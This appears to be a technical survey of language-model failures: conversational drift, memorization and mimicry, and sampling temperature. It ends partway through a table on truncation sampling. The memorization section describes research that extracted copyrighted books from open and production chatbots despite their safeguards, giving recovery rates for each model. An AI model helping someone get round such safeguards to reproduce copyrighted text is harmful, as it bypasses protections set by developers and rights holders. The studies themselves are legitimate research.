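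Instead, some networks learned the pairing method. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects, and then used something like pairing to find the right one among the rest. Checking odd or even is easy, but networks seem to have trouble with the pairing that follows, and some that used this second method did much worse on long lists. Which method a network learned depended largely on chance.

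These networks had special training on shuffles. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied problems in ordinary language about putting, removing and moving objects. It found that the network gathers the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear. It didn't find a running record that the network updates as it reads. The network handles removal with a fragile "suppression tag" that applies globally, which presumably causes trouble when an object is taken away and later put back.

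If models handle long biographies in the same way, the network has to work out Ruth Oakshott's current employer again each time the text depends on it. This fits the claim in the four-way division that poor state tracking causes drift, though these experiments used short problems and didn't measure drift in long texts.

### Writing the steps down

In principle, writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on depth. After reading the first swap, the model can write "the ball is under cup 5". That sentence is now in the context, so the model has to apply only one more swap at the next step. Each new token is another pass through the whole network, so the more the model writes, the more steps it can do in sequence. However, *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) points out that the extra text grows in proportion to the number of updates and makes the context considerably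 longer.

The practical gains are large. On the adding task, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, completed more than 100 steps in one reply. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small open models as agents that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent had to work that out from the history, which was always in the context. Without written reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning before each action, the figure was about 2 percent, even when the software deleted the reasoning after each turn. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length removed the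 benefit, so the content of the text mattered.

StateBench, the newest test of state tracking, sorts problems into four levels of difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench and uses it to test Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The biography examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of change | Biography example | Result for the four models |
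|---|---|---|
| A value that never changes | Oakshott was born in Leeds | Strong |
| A new value replaces the old one | She leaves Leeds for Kew | Strong |
| A change that depends on the old value | She publishes two more papers | Falls to chance on long inputs |
| Two values change places | She and a colleague swap offices | Falls to chance on long inputs |

"Long" here means between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, nearly all of them updates. The depth limit can't fully explain these failures, because the paper proves that an idealized transformer can solve every problem in the third row, and models that write out their reasoning aren't restricted to a fixed number of steps. Perhaps the models don't write out thousands of updates in full, or make a mistake when they do.

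Format also affects how well models track state. Smaller open models tracked the same sequence of updates much better in some wordings than in others. They did worse when the updates looked like changes to spreadsheet cells than when they followed the format of a well-known long-context test. A formal limit on state tracking would apply equally to both formats, so it would not explain the difference.

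### Attention to early instructions

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token it processes, the network scores that token and all earlier ones for relevance, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. Each layer has many units, called attention heads, that do this in parallel.

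Attention weights add up to 1, so the average weight per token falls as the context grows. If every token got the same weight, a 200-token instruction would get 20 percent of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1 percent in a context of 20,000. Real attention is very uneven, so an important instruction can keep a large share, but nothing guarantees that it will.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on models that are now several generations old. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, which is the developer's instruction at the start of the context. One such instruction was to always reply in French. At each round, they asked one of the chatbots a test question, and a short program checked whether the answer followed that chatbot's system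 prompt.

Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instruction less and less as each one went on, and the decline was significant within eight rounds. It also gradually began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, though it had seen only that chatbot's messages and not the instruction itself.

The researchers then measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt. It stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If attention simply spread evenly over a growing text, the share would have fallen steadily throughout. The drops suggest that the other speaker's text reduces attention to the prompt more than the chatbot's own text does.

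This is weaker evidence than it looks. The published attention curves come from one attention head in LLaMA2-7B, a much smaller model than the one in the drift test, and the researchers say that they show only that the two declines happen together. They also tried an intervention, called split-softmax, that raises the prompt's share of attention:

new share = (old share)^k, with k between 0 and 1

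With k = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. After this change, the chatbot followed its instructions better but scored worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The result shows that attention to the prompt affects how well the chatbot follows instructions, but not that a loss of attention caused the original drift, since extra attention might help whatever the cause was.

### Does length itself do harm?

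If diluted attention were the main problem, any long context should be harmful, whatever it contained. The measurements disagree about this.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs greatly reduced the performance of two small models. On a task that involved summing variables, Llama3-8B could still find the numbers but often failed to use them. Its accuracy dropped 59 percent from a baseline of 96, while its retrieval of the relevant text dropped only 8 percent.

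*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that many earlier studies changed the length and content of the context together, so their results couldn't show which one hurt performance. It finds that when the task is to retrieve a fact, neutral filler barely hurts performance, and most of the loss comes from competing passages that resemble the right one. The paper also describes earlier work in which a model had to give the latest value of something that kept changing. Old values interfered more as they accumulated, and accuracy fell towards zero. A biography that mentions six of Oakshott's employers has the same problem, because the other five can be mistaken for the current one.

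Newer models seem to tolerate long contexts fairly well. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of visual puzzles with unrelated puzzles that had no solutions attached. When the context grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's score fell from 44.2 to 42.0 and GPT-5.4's from 28.2 to 24.6, but neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs. The shortest context was already as long as a novel, so the comparison can't detect any harm that sets in at shorter lengths.

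These results are compatible if length hurts weak models and hard calculations more than it hurts retrieval in strong models. Either way, dilution alone can't explain the drift in Laban and colleagues' split tasks, which took only a few messages. Rival text is a better candidate explanation because it can do harm in a short context too.

### Learning from its own mistakes

A base model learns to continue text the way such text usually continues. If a worksheet contains five wrong answers, the sixth is probably wrong too, because whoever filled it in seems to know the subject poorly. A model that has learned this pattern may apply it to its own wrong answers in a conversation. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

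The study's main task was a long version of the adding exercise. The context contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, were still free of errors after 15 turns.

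Some of this is just small risks adding up, but the risk of an error per turn also rose. Sinha and colleagues scored whether the change from one total to the next was correct, so an early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong. Even by this measure, accuracy declined over the conversation.

The growing length of the context and the mistakes accumulating in it could each explain the decline in accuracy. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share of errors in them, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Any decline with an entirely correct history had to come from length, and any further decline when they added errors at the same length had to come from those errors.

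The tests showed both effects. Small models did worse at turn 100 even with a perfect history. Very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, had almost no trouble with length at this scale when their history was correct, but they still showed self-conditioning, with accuracy falling as the share of planted errors rose.

Qwen3 models with reasoning mode turned on, by contrast, were about as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the right answer rather than continue the pattern in front of them. It may also help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and that the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier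 errors.

There are signs of self-conditioning outside the laboratory task. The researchers read annotated failures from three tests of agents and judged that 20 to 48 percent of them, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. Many of these agents repeated an earlier mistake until they ran out of options. The count is subjective, and an agent might repeat itself simply because it never found a better idea.

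Self-conditioning also doesn't explain where the first mistake comes from. In the adding task, it probably comes from state tracking. The models could look up numbers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, and they could add pairs of numbers almost perfectly too, but they made mistakes when they had to keep a running total. So errors in state tracking can start the drift, and self-conditioning can then make it worse.

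### Which cause matters in an ordinary chat

Few conversations contain anything like the five cups. Someone planning a dinner might move it from Tuesday to Thursday, a simple replacement that current models handle well, then add a guest, which is one increment rather than thousands. So the formal limits on state tracking probably explain little of the drift in everyday chats. They matter more for programming. Many of the short Python programs examined for StateBench were very sensitive to changes in a variable partway through, as StateBench's harder problems are.

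Length also doesn't explain drift well in most chats, which are short compared with what current models can handle. The content of the conversation explains it better, since earlier messages in Laban and colleagues' tests still hurt performance after a final message had repeated every requirement.

It is hard to tell whether the harm comes from imitating errors or from competition between passages. If a chatbot tells Jay that his snowballs will take three hours when the correct answer is five, the model may build on that mistake, but the wrong answer also competes with the correct one. Planted errors in the adding task compete in the same way, because they put totals in the context that don't follow from the numbers.

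Newer models still lost accuracy on Laban and colleagues' split tasks, so the result for reasoning models may not mean that this problem is going away. A difference between those tasks and the adding task could explain the loss. To update a running total, a model needs one number from the past and can ignore the rest. In a conversation, the earlier replies contain assumptions that the user may have accepted, so ignoring them would often be wrong.

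Standing instructions are a partial exception, because competition from the user's messages explains drift from them better than the other causes do. When a chatbot told to reply in French switches to English, it hasn't lost track of a changing state, and it may not have made any mistake before the switch. This explanation also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's persona depends mostly on what the user has just written.

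The most plausible main cause of drift in ordinary conversation is harmful content in the history, with length and formal state tracking well behind. This ranking is a judgement based on separate experiments, none of which varied all three causes in the same natural conversations.

### What the remedies change

A remedy for one cause of drift may have no effect on another. The table shows the effect to expect under each mechanism.

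| Remedy | On state tracking | On attention | On error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | Saves the model from working out the state again, if the record is current | Puts the relevant fact in a short, recent passage | Preserves any error that gets into the record |
| Summary of the conversation | Replaces many updates with one result | Shortens the context and removes rivals | Removes old errors, unless the summary repeats them |
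| Restated instructions | None | Moves the instruction closer to the end | None, because the errors stay in the context |
| Reasoning before each reply | Adds sequential steps | Helps the model find relevant passages | Strong in one test, uncertain in conversation |

External memory works best when ordinary software keeps the record. A five-line program can track the cups through a million swaps without an error. Notes written by the model are less dependable because they go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi tested cases in which an agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked and was later told that the lock had been switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes available and in 10 without them. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases.

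Notes can still help. In episodes twice as long, Qwen3-8B reasoned before each action, and it broke the rule in 4.6 percent of attempts when it lost its earlier reasoning and in 1.7 percent when it kept it. Notes seem to help when the history is long and to do harm when something has changed since the model wrote them.

Summaries have a related weakness. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* studies memories that a model repeatedly condenses into general lessons. Performance collapsed as the rewriting continued. The paper attributes this to faulty abstraction, because padding the context to a similar or greater length did much less damage. A summary can also turn a guess into a fact. If a chatbot writes that Oakshott "may have studied at Durham" and the summary says that she studied there, the model writes the next chapter with no sign that the claim was uncertain.

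Deleting old turns is cruder, but it can work. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B, a model without a reasoning mode, and it stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. The adding task suits this method unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. In a biography, the same window would soon delete facts the model still needs, such as the subject's birthplace.

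Restating an instruction mainly helps with attention. In the French-reply experiments, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better than split-softmax late in a conversation but worse near the start. Repetition also uses up context, and it can't correct a wrong total or a premature answer.

Reasoning addresses more causes of drift than the other remedies do. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that reasoning substantially improved counting over long contexts, and that models with reasoning picked out the relevant items, while models without it searched more broadly and built up noisier counts. Telling a model to check its own work is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their previous total at every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first, then did worse because the checks filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning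 models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking old ones.

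## Mimicry: copying and imitation in place of original output

Mimicry is harder to spot than drift. A patient reader can find drift by comparing two pages of the same biography, but a copied paragraph may be true, consistent and well written. Mimicry can mean copying one training example, as with the paragraph from Ruth Oakshott's obituary, or reproducing a pattern that thousands of texts share, as with the curious child in a garden.

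Mimicry is usually explained as overfitting to the training examples, but this should account for copying better than for imitation. Imitation draws on patterns that are common in the training text, and these are usually common in new text too, so learning them improves a model's predictions. The evidence mostly supports this, though large language models can copy without much overfitting in the textbook sense.

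### When a match counts as memorization

The standard test for memorization checks whether a model can finish a text from its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, using greedy decoding, outputs *s* when prompted with a *k*-token string that directly precedes *s* in the training data. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model outputs "555-6789" when prompted with "My phone number is", the number is extractable with four words of context.

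Many later papers call this "discoverable" memorization, and use "extractable" for text that an adversary could get a model to produce. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes discoverable memorization as a loose upper bound on what an adversary could recover, and the results of actual attacks as a loose lower bound.

A match also has to be long enough to be evidence of copying, since anyone can write "two cups on the table" without having read a particular novel. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

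In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much short matches can overstate memorization. They asked OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, to complete Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the 10-token endings of about 7.5 percent of passages from its training data and about 1.8 percent of comparable passages it had never seen. So about a quarter of the apparent memorization was text the model could predict without having seen it.

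They turn this comparison into a formal test. For each text, they compute a score, such as the probability that the model generates it, and compare that score with the scores of *N* similar texts that weren't in the training data:

p = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 unseen texts score as high as the suspect one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent. A text the model hadn't seen would get a value that low at most 0.5 percent of the time. This guarantee holds only if the unseen texts are similar to the suspect one, which is hard to ensure when all of them are newer.

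One earlier test for memorization, which had no such comparison, counted a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorized by Llama 2 13B. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied the same test to a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, and it passed too. The test therefore couldn't show that the model had memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

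### What makes copying more likely

Carlini and colleagues found three factors that make copying more likely. They tested GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, on text from their own training data:

- Model size: a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
- Repetition: the models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the risk climbed steadily for passages that occurred up to 900 times.
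- Length of prompt: the largest model completed 33 percent of the passages when given 50 tokens of context, and 65 percent when given 450.

The study deliberately sampled a lot of repeated text, so its completion rates are far higher than they would be for typical text. The trends matter more, and the study has a good control for them. GPT-2, which was trained on different text, correctly completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 got right were mostly number sequences and stock phrases.

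Larger models tend to memorize more, but there are exceptions. *Shared Path* (2025) found that exact memorization in one family of multilingual models rose from 0.32 percent at 1.3 billion parameters to 1.56 percent at 13 billion. In another family, the largest model memorized less than a smaller one. These tests used outputs of only 15 tokens, so some matches may just be predictable phrases.

A user who pastes in the first half of Oakshott's obituary therefore makes the chatbot more likely to continue with the second. Software that blocks exact matches may not help much, because a model that can't copy verbatim becomes more likely to produce a slightly altered version, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023).

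These findings don't fit the textbook idea of overfitting well, because larger models usually predict new text better yet copy more. The same survey reports that removing duplicates from the training data cut memorization by up to tenfold and also improved the models' predictions overall. A language model can evidently overfit a much-repeated passage while performing well on everything else.

### How much a model can hold

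Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that producing a text doesn't prove that a model memorized it. A model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. They measure memorization by compression instead. The more probable a text is under a model, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help. They then subtract what any good model would know:

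unintended memorization = bits needed with a reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

The reference model represents general knowledge of the language. If encoding a sentence from Oakshott's obituary takes 120 bits with the reference model and only 50 with the model under test, the model under test holds 70 bits of information about that particular sentence. If encoding it takes 130 bits with the model under test, the measured amount is zero.

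Researchers trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, to measure how much a model can store in total. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount a model stored grew with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

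When trained on real text, the models memorized individual examples until they reached capacity. With more data than that, they memorized less of each example and began to generalize, learning patterns that also hold in new text. Their predictions on new text got worse as the amount of data approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. This may be because a model at capacity can fit more in only by storing what its examples have in common.

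The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter isn't universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach, but with random labels instead of random sequences, and got only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. Both studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for large models, which is a big extrapolation, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. A recent model of that size was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, so it could store only a small fraction of it. But if a good model can compress a novel of 500,000 characters to one bit per character, storing the novel would take only about 140,000 parameters, or 0.0002 percent of a model with 70 billion.

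Duplicated text helps explain why researchers reach such different conclusions about memorization. When Morris and colleagues trained models on a large enough set of text with no duplicates, the models completed passages from the training set almost exactly as often as passages they had never seen, so all the successful "extraction" was generalization. Ordinary training data does contain repeated passages, because it includes famous books that people quote over and over.

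### Books recovered from language models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. For each overlapping 100-token passage in a book, the study calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. A passage was counted as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which is very high for an exact match of this length. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90 percent, the probability of producing all 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

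The table shows how much of two novels lies in passages that a model would reproduce at least 1 percent of the time.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on a collection that includes both books. The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel. Yet only about 0.6 percent of random passages from the collection were extractable from this model. A model with a low average extraction rate can therefore still have memorized a few books almost completely.

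Most of the models memorized very little of most of the books, even though half of the 200 were chosen by hand and included many popular titles. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on four books published after Llama 3.1 was trained. In the example they show, only the copyright notice and popular quotations counted as extracted.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but some have reproduced long passages too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8 percent of the same *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. These figures count only long stretches of nearly exact text. They can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. The researchers tried eleven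 books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10 percent or less. The results are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see today, because the researchers were trying hard to extract the text and all four models date from 2025 or earlier.

A more recent claim has weaker support. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that modified versions of commercial models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper objects that the measure used counts matches of only five words, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the book, which may have leaked its wording. The measure also pools matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of matching a given phrase by luck on each attempt, it would match that phrase at least once in 100 attempts about 87 percent of the time.

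Cooper co-wrote both of the other book studies, so Cooper isn't neutral. The objection still seems right, since nobody applied the same measure to books the models hadn't seen. Cooper accepts that some of the longest matches, at hundreds of words, are genuine, and thinks it plausible that such models hold a great deal of undiscovered text.

### Image models learn to copy late

Overfitting explains copying better in diffusion models. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained image generators on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They checked at many points during training how good the generated images were and how many were copies.

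With the main network tested, good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs were in the training set. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per photograph. That leaves about 200,000 steps in which the model makes good images without copying if there are 1,000 photographs, and 2.9 million if there are 10,000. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would begin before the images were any good, so there would be no safe point to stop training.

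The model's error on new photographs began to rise before the copies appeared, so overfitting preceded copying, as the four-way division suggests. Larger networks reached both stages sooner. Beyond a certain amount of data, which depends on the network, copying should not begin however long training lasts.

Models trained on more data start copying later, even when every model has trained on each of its photographs equally often. The researchers tested this by using the entire training set at every step, which ruled out the possibility that copying was delayed only because the model had trained on each photograph fewer times. They attribute the delay to networks learning smooth functions first, since a function that fits every training image exactly is very jagged. The same tendency toward smoothness also causes the blended images described under hallucination.

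This is consistent with the finding that language models copy repeated text. Repeating one obituary a hundred times gives it more weight than other obituaries, while training on the whole dataset a hundred times gives them all equal weight.

### A test for authenticity

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, score generated data on three properties: how realistic it is, how much of the variety in real data it covers, and whether it is new. They call the third property authenticity, in a sense close to the narrow one used here.

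The test finds the training example nearest to a generated sample, and counts the sample as a copy if it is closer to that example than any other training example is. Suppose the training data consists of the numbers 2 and 5, and the model generates 2.5. The nearest training example is 2, at a distance of 0.5, and the only other example, 5, is at a distance of 3 from 2. Since 0.5 is less than 3, the test counts 2.5 as a copy.

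Bonnaire and colleagues use a different rule. They count an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The two rules can disagree:

| Generated number | Distance to nearest training number | Distance to second nearest | Alaa and colleagues | Bonnaire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Copy | Copy |
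| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Copy | New |
| 9 | 4 | 7 | New | New |

It seems odd to call 3.5 a copy when it is halfway between its two neighbours. The authenticity test is strict wherever training examples are sparse, but it can also be too lenient. If the training data contains Oakshott's obituary twice, each copy has a nearest neighbour at a distance of zero, so a chatbot's version with one word changed would pass as new. Repeated texts are the ones models are most likely to copy, so anyone who uses this test should remove duplicates first.

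Text raises the further problem of how to measure the distance between two documents. A long, mostly original biography could be far from every document in the training data even if it contains one stolen paragraph.

### Popular falsehoods and borrowed styles

A model that imitates human writing can repeat common misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model tested answered truthfully 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful.

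This is nearly the opposite of overfitting. The myth about knuckles appears in new text as well as in the training text, so a model that predicts human writing better is also more likely to repeat the myth. The user wanted a true answer, but the model has learned what people write. The answer is also a hallucination, though its cause differs from that of Oakshott's invented medal because the false claim appeared many times in the training text.

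*TruthfulQA*, a test of mimicry, is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a newer model may have trained on them, and a high score could reflect memorization of the test.

A model can also imitate another model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers at first rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but very little of its factual knowledge. Overfitting is again a poor explanation, because the style carried over to questions that weren't in the training data. The models are small and old by current standards, but the study is still a good reason to distrust ratings based on how an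 answer sounds.

Imitation can also make writing more uniform. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave Llama and Mistral models the openings of millions of Wikipedia and news articles, and question titles from a forum, had the models write the rest, and compared the sentences with the human originals. On most measures of grammar and readability, the models' text varied less and contained fewer extreme cases, such as unusually complex sentences. Most of the models had already been through post-training, which can itself reduce variety, so the study doesn't show whether the narrowing began in pretraining.

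### Different models, similar answers

If every model imitates the same patterns, switching to another chatbot won't produce a fresh idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer. For their main tests, they used 100 of these and had each of 25 models respond to each request 50 times. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored pairs of responses by cosine similarity. The score is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

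Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of responses compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores are high partly because all the responses answer the same request. *Artificial Hivemind* compares them with responses to unrelated requests, which have little in common, though its current text describes that comparison as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas,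 such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on the method used to separate the ideas. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of all pairs did. So the effect is real, but smaller than it first appeared.

The metaphors for time formed one dominant group and many small ones, not two groups. In the critics' own sample of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. A weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and more than 30 other comparisons were rarer still. These percentages overlap because some responses offered several metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tried.

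Neither study shows that people would do better. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a model that keeps choosing it may be closely reproducing human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human writers but threw out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The cause of the similarity between models is unknown. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping data, or that models may have been trained on one another's output, as Gudibande and colleagues did deliberately with their imitation models. Changing the request reduces the similarity somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less conventional metaphors, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent among the responses they could classify. However, they could classify far fewer responses to this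 request, and they didn't check whether the new metaphors were any good.

### Overfitting and mode collapse

"Mode collapse" describes this kind of sameness better than "overfitting" does. An overfitted model stays too close to its training examples but can reproduce many different ones. A collapsed model produces only a few of the possible kinds of output, and these need not match any training example.

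Suppose that half of the biographies in the training data open with a birth, 30 percent with a discovery and 20 percent with a death. A model that copies its openings word for word from those biographies could still use the three types in the right proportions. Another model might write an original sentence every time but open with a birth in 96 percent of cases. Schaeffer and colleagues measure variety with an "effective number":

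effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

pᵢ is the share of option i. Three equally common options give an effective number of 3. In this example, the training data and the model that copies it both have an effective number of 2.8. If the second model splits its remaining 4 percent equally between discoveries and deaths, its effective number is 1.2, although it has copied nothing.

Overfitting and collapse can work against each other. A model that produces only one kind of opening can't be reproducing most of its training examples. There is therefore no obvious reason why a remedy for overfitting, such as removing duplicates or stopping training earlier, would cure collapse.

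### Whether all writing is imitation

Mimicry counts as a failure only when somebody wanted new or reasoned output. People learn language by imitation too, most sentences reuse familiar phrases, and a model that never imitated anything couldn't write English. A user who asks for the first line of *1984* wants an exact copy, while one who asks for an original poem has a reason to complain if the chatbot supplies somebody else's. Whether an output is a failure therefore depends on the request as well as on how closely the output resembles existing text.

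A stronger objection is that models need to memorize facts. A model can't work out Oakshott's birthday from general patterns. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) proves a related result. When rare cases make up much of the data, a learner may have to memorize individual examples to get the lowest possible error.

This objection holds for facts but not for copied prose. A chatbot can store that Oakshott was born in Leeds in 1912 and put it in a new sentence, without keeping the journalist's paragraph about her last years. If both the date and the paragraph appeared only in the obituary, Morris and colleagues' measure would count both as unintended memorization, though a user who asked for an accurate and original biography would want only the date.

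## Randomness: sampling temperature and loss of structure

Unlike the other three failures, randomness is supposed to come from how the software draws tokens. The usual suspect is the sampling temperature, T. With T added to the softmax formula, a token i with score zᵢ has this probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The method is older than today's language models, and *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites a paper on it from 1985. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, which score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the formula gives these probabilities:

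| Temperature | Score 2.0 | Score 1.0 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. The first token is about 45 times as likely as the third at a temperature of 0.5, seven times as likely at 1, and less than three times as likely at 2. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software uses greedy decoding when the temperature is set to 0.

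### One bad token in five hundred

A temperature of 2 can do more harm with a real vocabulary than with three tokens, because a real vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens or more, and most of them would be wrong at any given point in a text. Suppose that one suitable token has a score of 20 and 100,000 unsuitable ones each have a score of 0.

| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token at each draw | Expected number in 500 draws |
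|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.000004% | 0.00002 |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 0.1 |
| 1.3 | 2% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 70 |
| 2.0 | 82% | 410 |

At a temperature of 1, nine out of ten texts of this length would contain no unsuitable tokens, while at 1.3 almost every text would contain several. The formula varies smoothly with temperature, but the text goes from clean to unreadable over a fairly narrow range of temperatures.

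Real scores are much more varied than this, and a sentence usually has more than one good continuation. The example also treats the draws as independent, which probably makes it too optimistic, since one odd token can lead to others.

The damage one wrong token does depends on the text. Readers will usually overlook a stray word in a biography, but a stray bracket can stop a program from running, and a missing quotation mark can make a data file unreadable to other software. Broken formatting is therefore often the first sign of trouble.

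### Cutting off the tail

Software can avoid most bad draws by discarding the least probable tokens first. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, compares several methods of doing this. Three are in common use:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities are.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, starts with the most probable token and keeps adding the next one until their total probability reaches p.
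- Min-p multiplies the highest probability by a fixed fraction and discards every token whose probability is below the result.

The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws a token as usual. The table shows how many of the three tokens from the first example remain when k is 2, p is 0.85 and the min-p fraction is 0.2.

| Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Min-p |
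|---|---|---|---|
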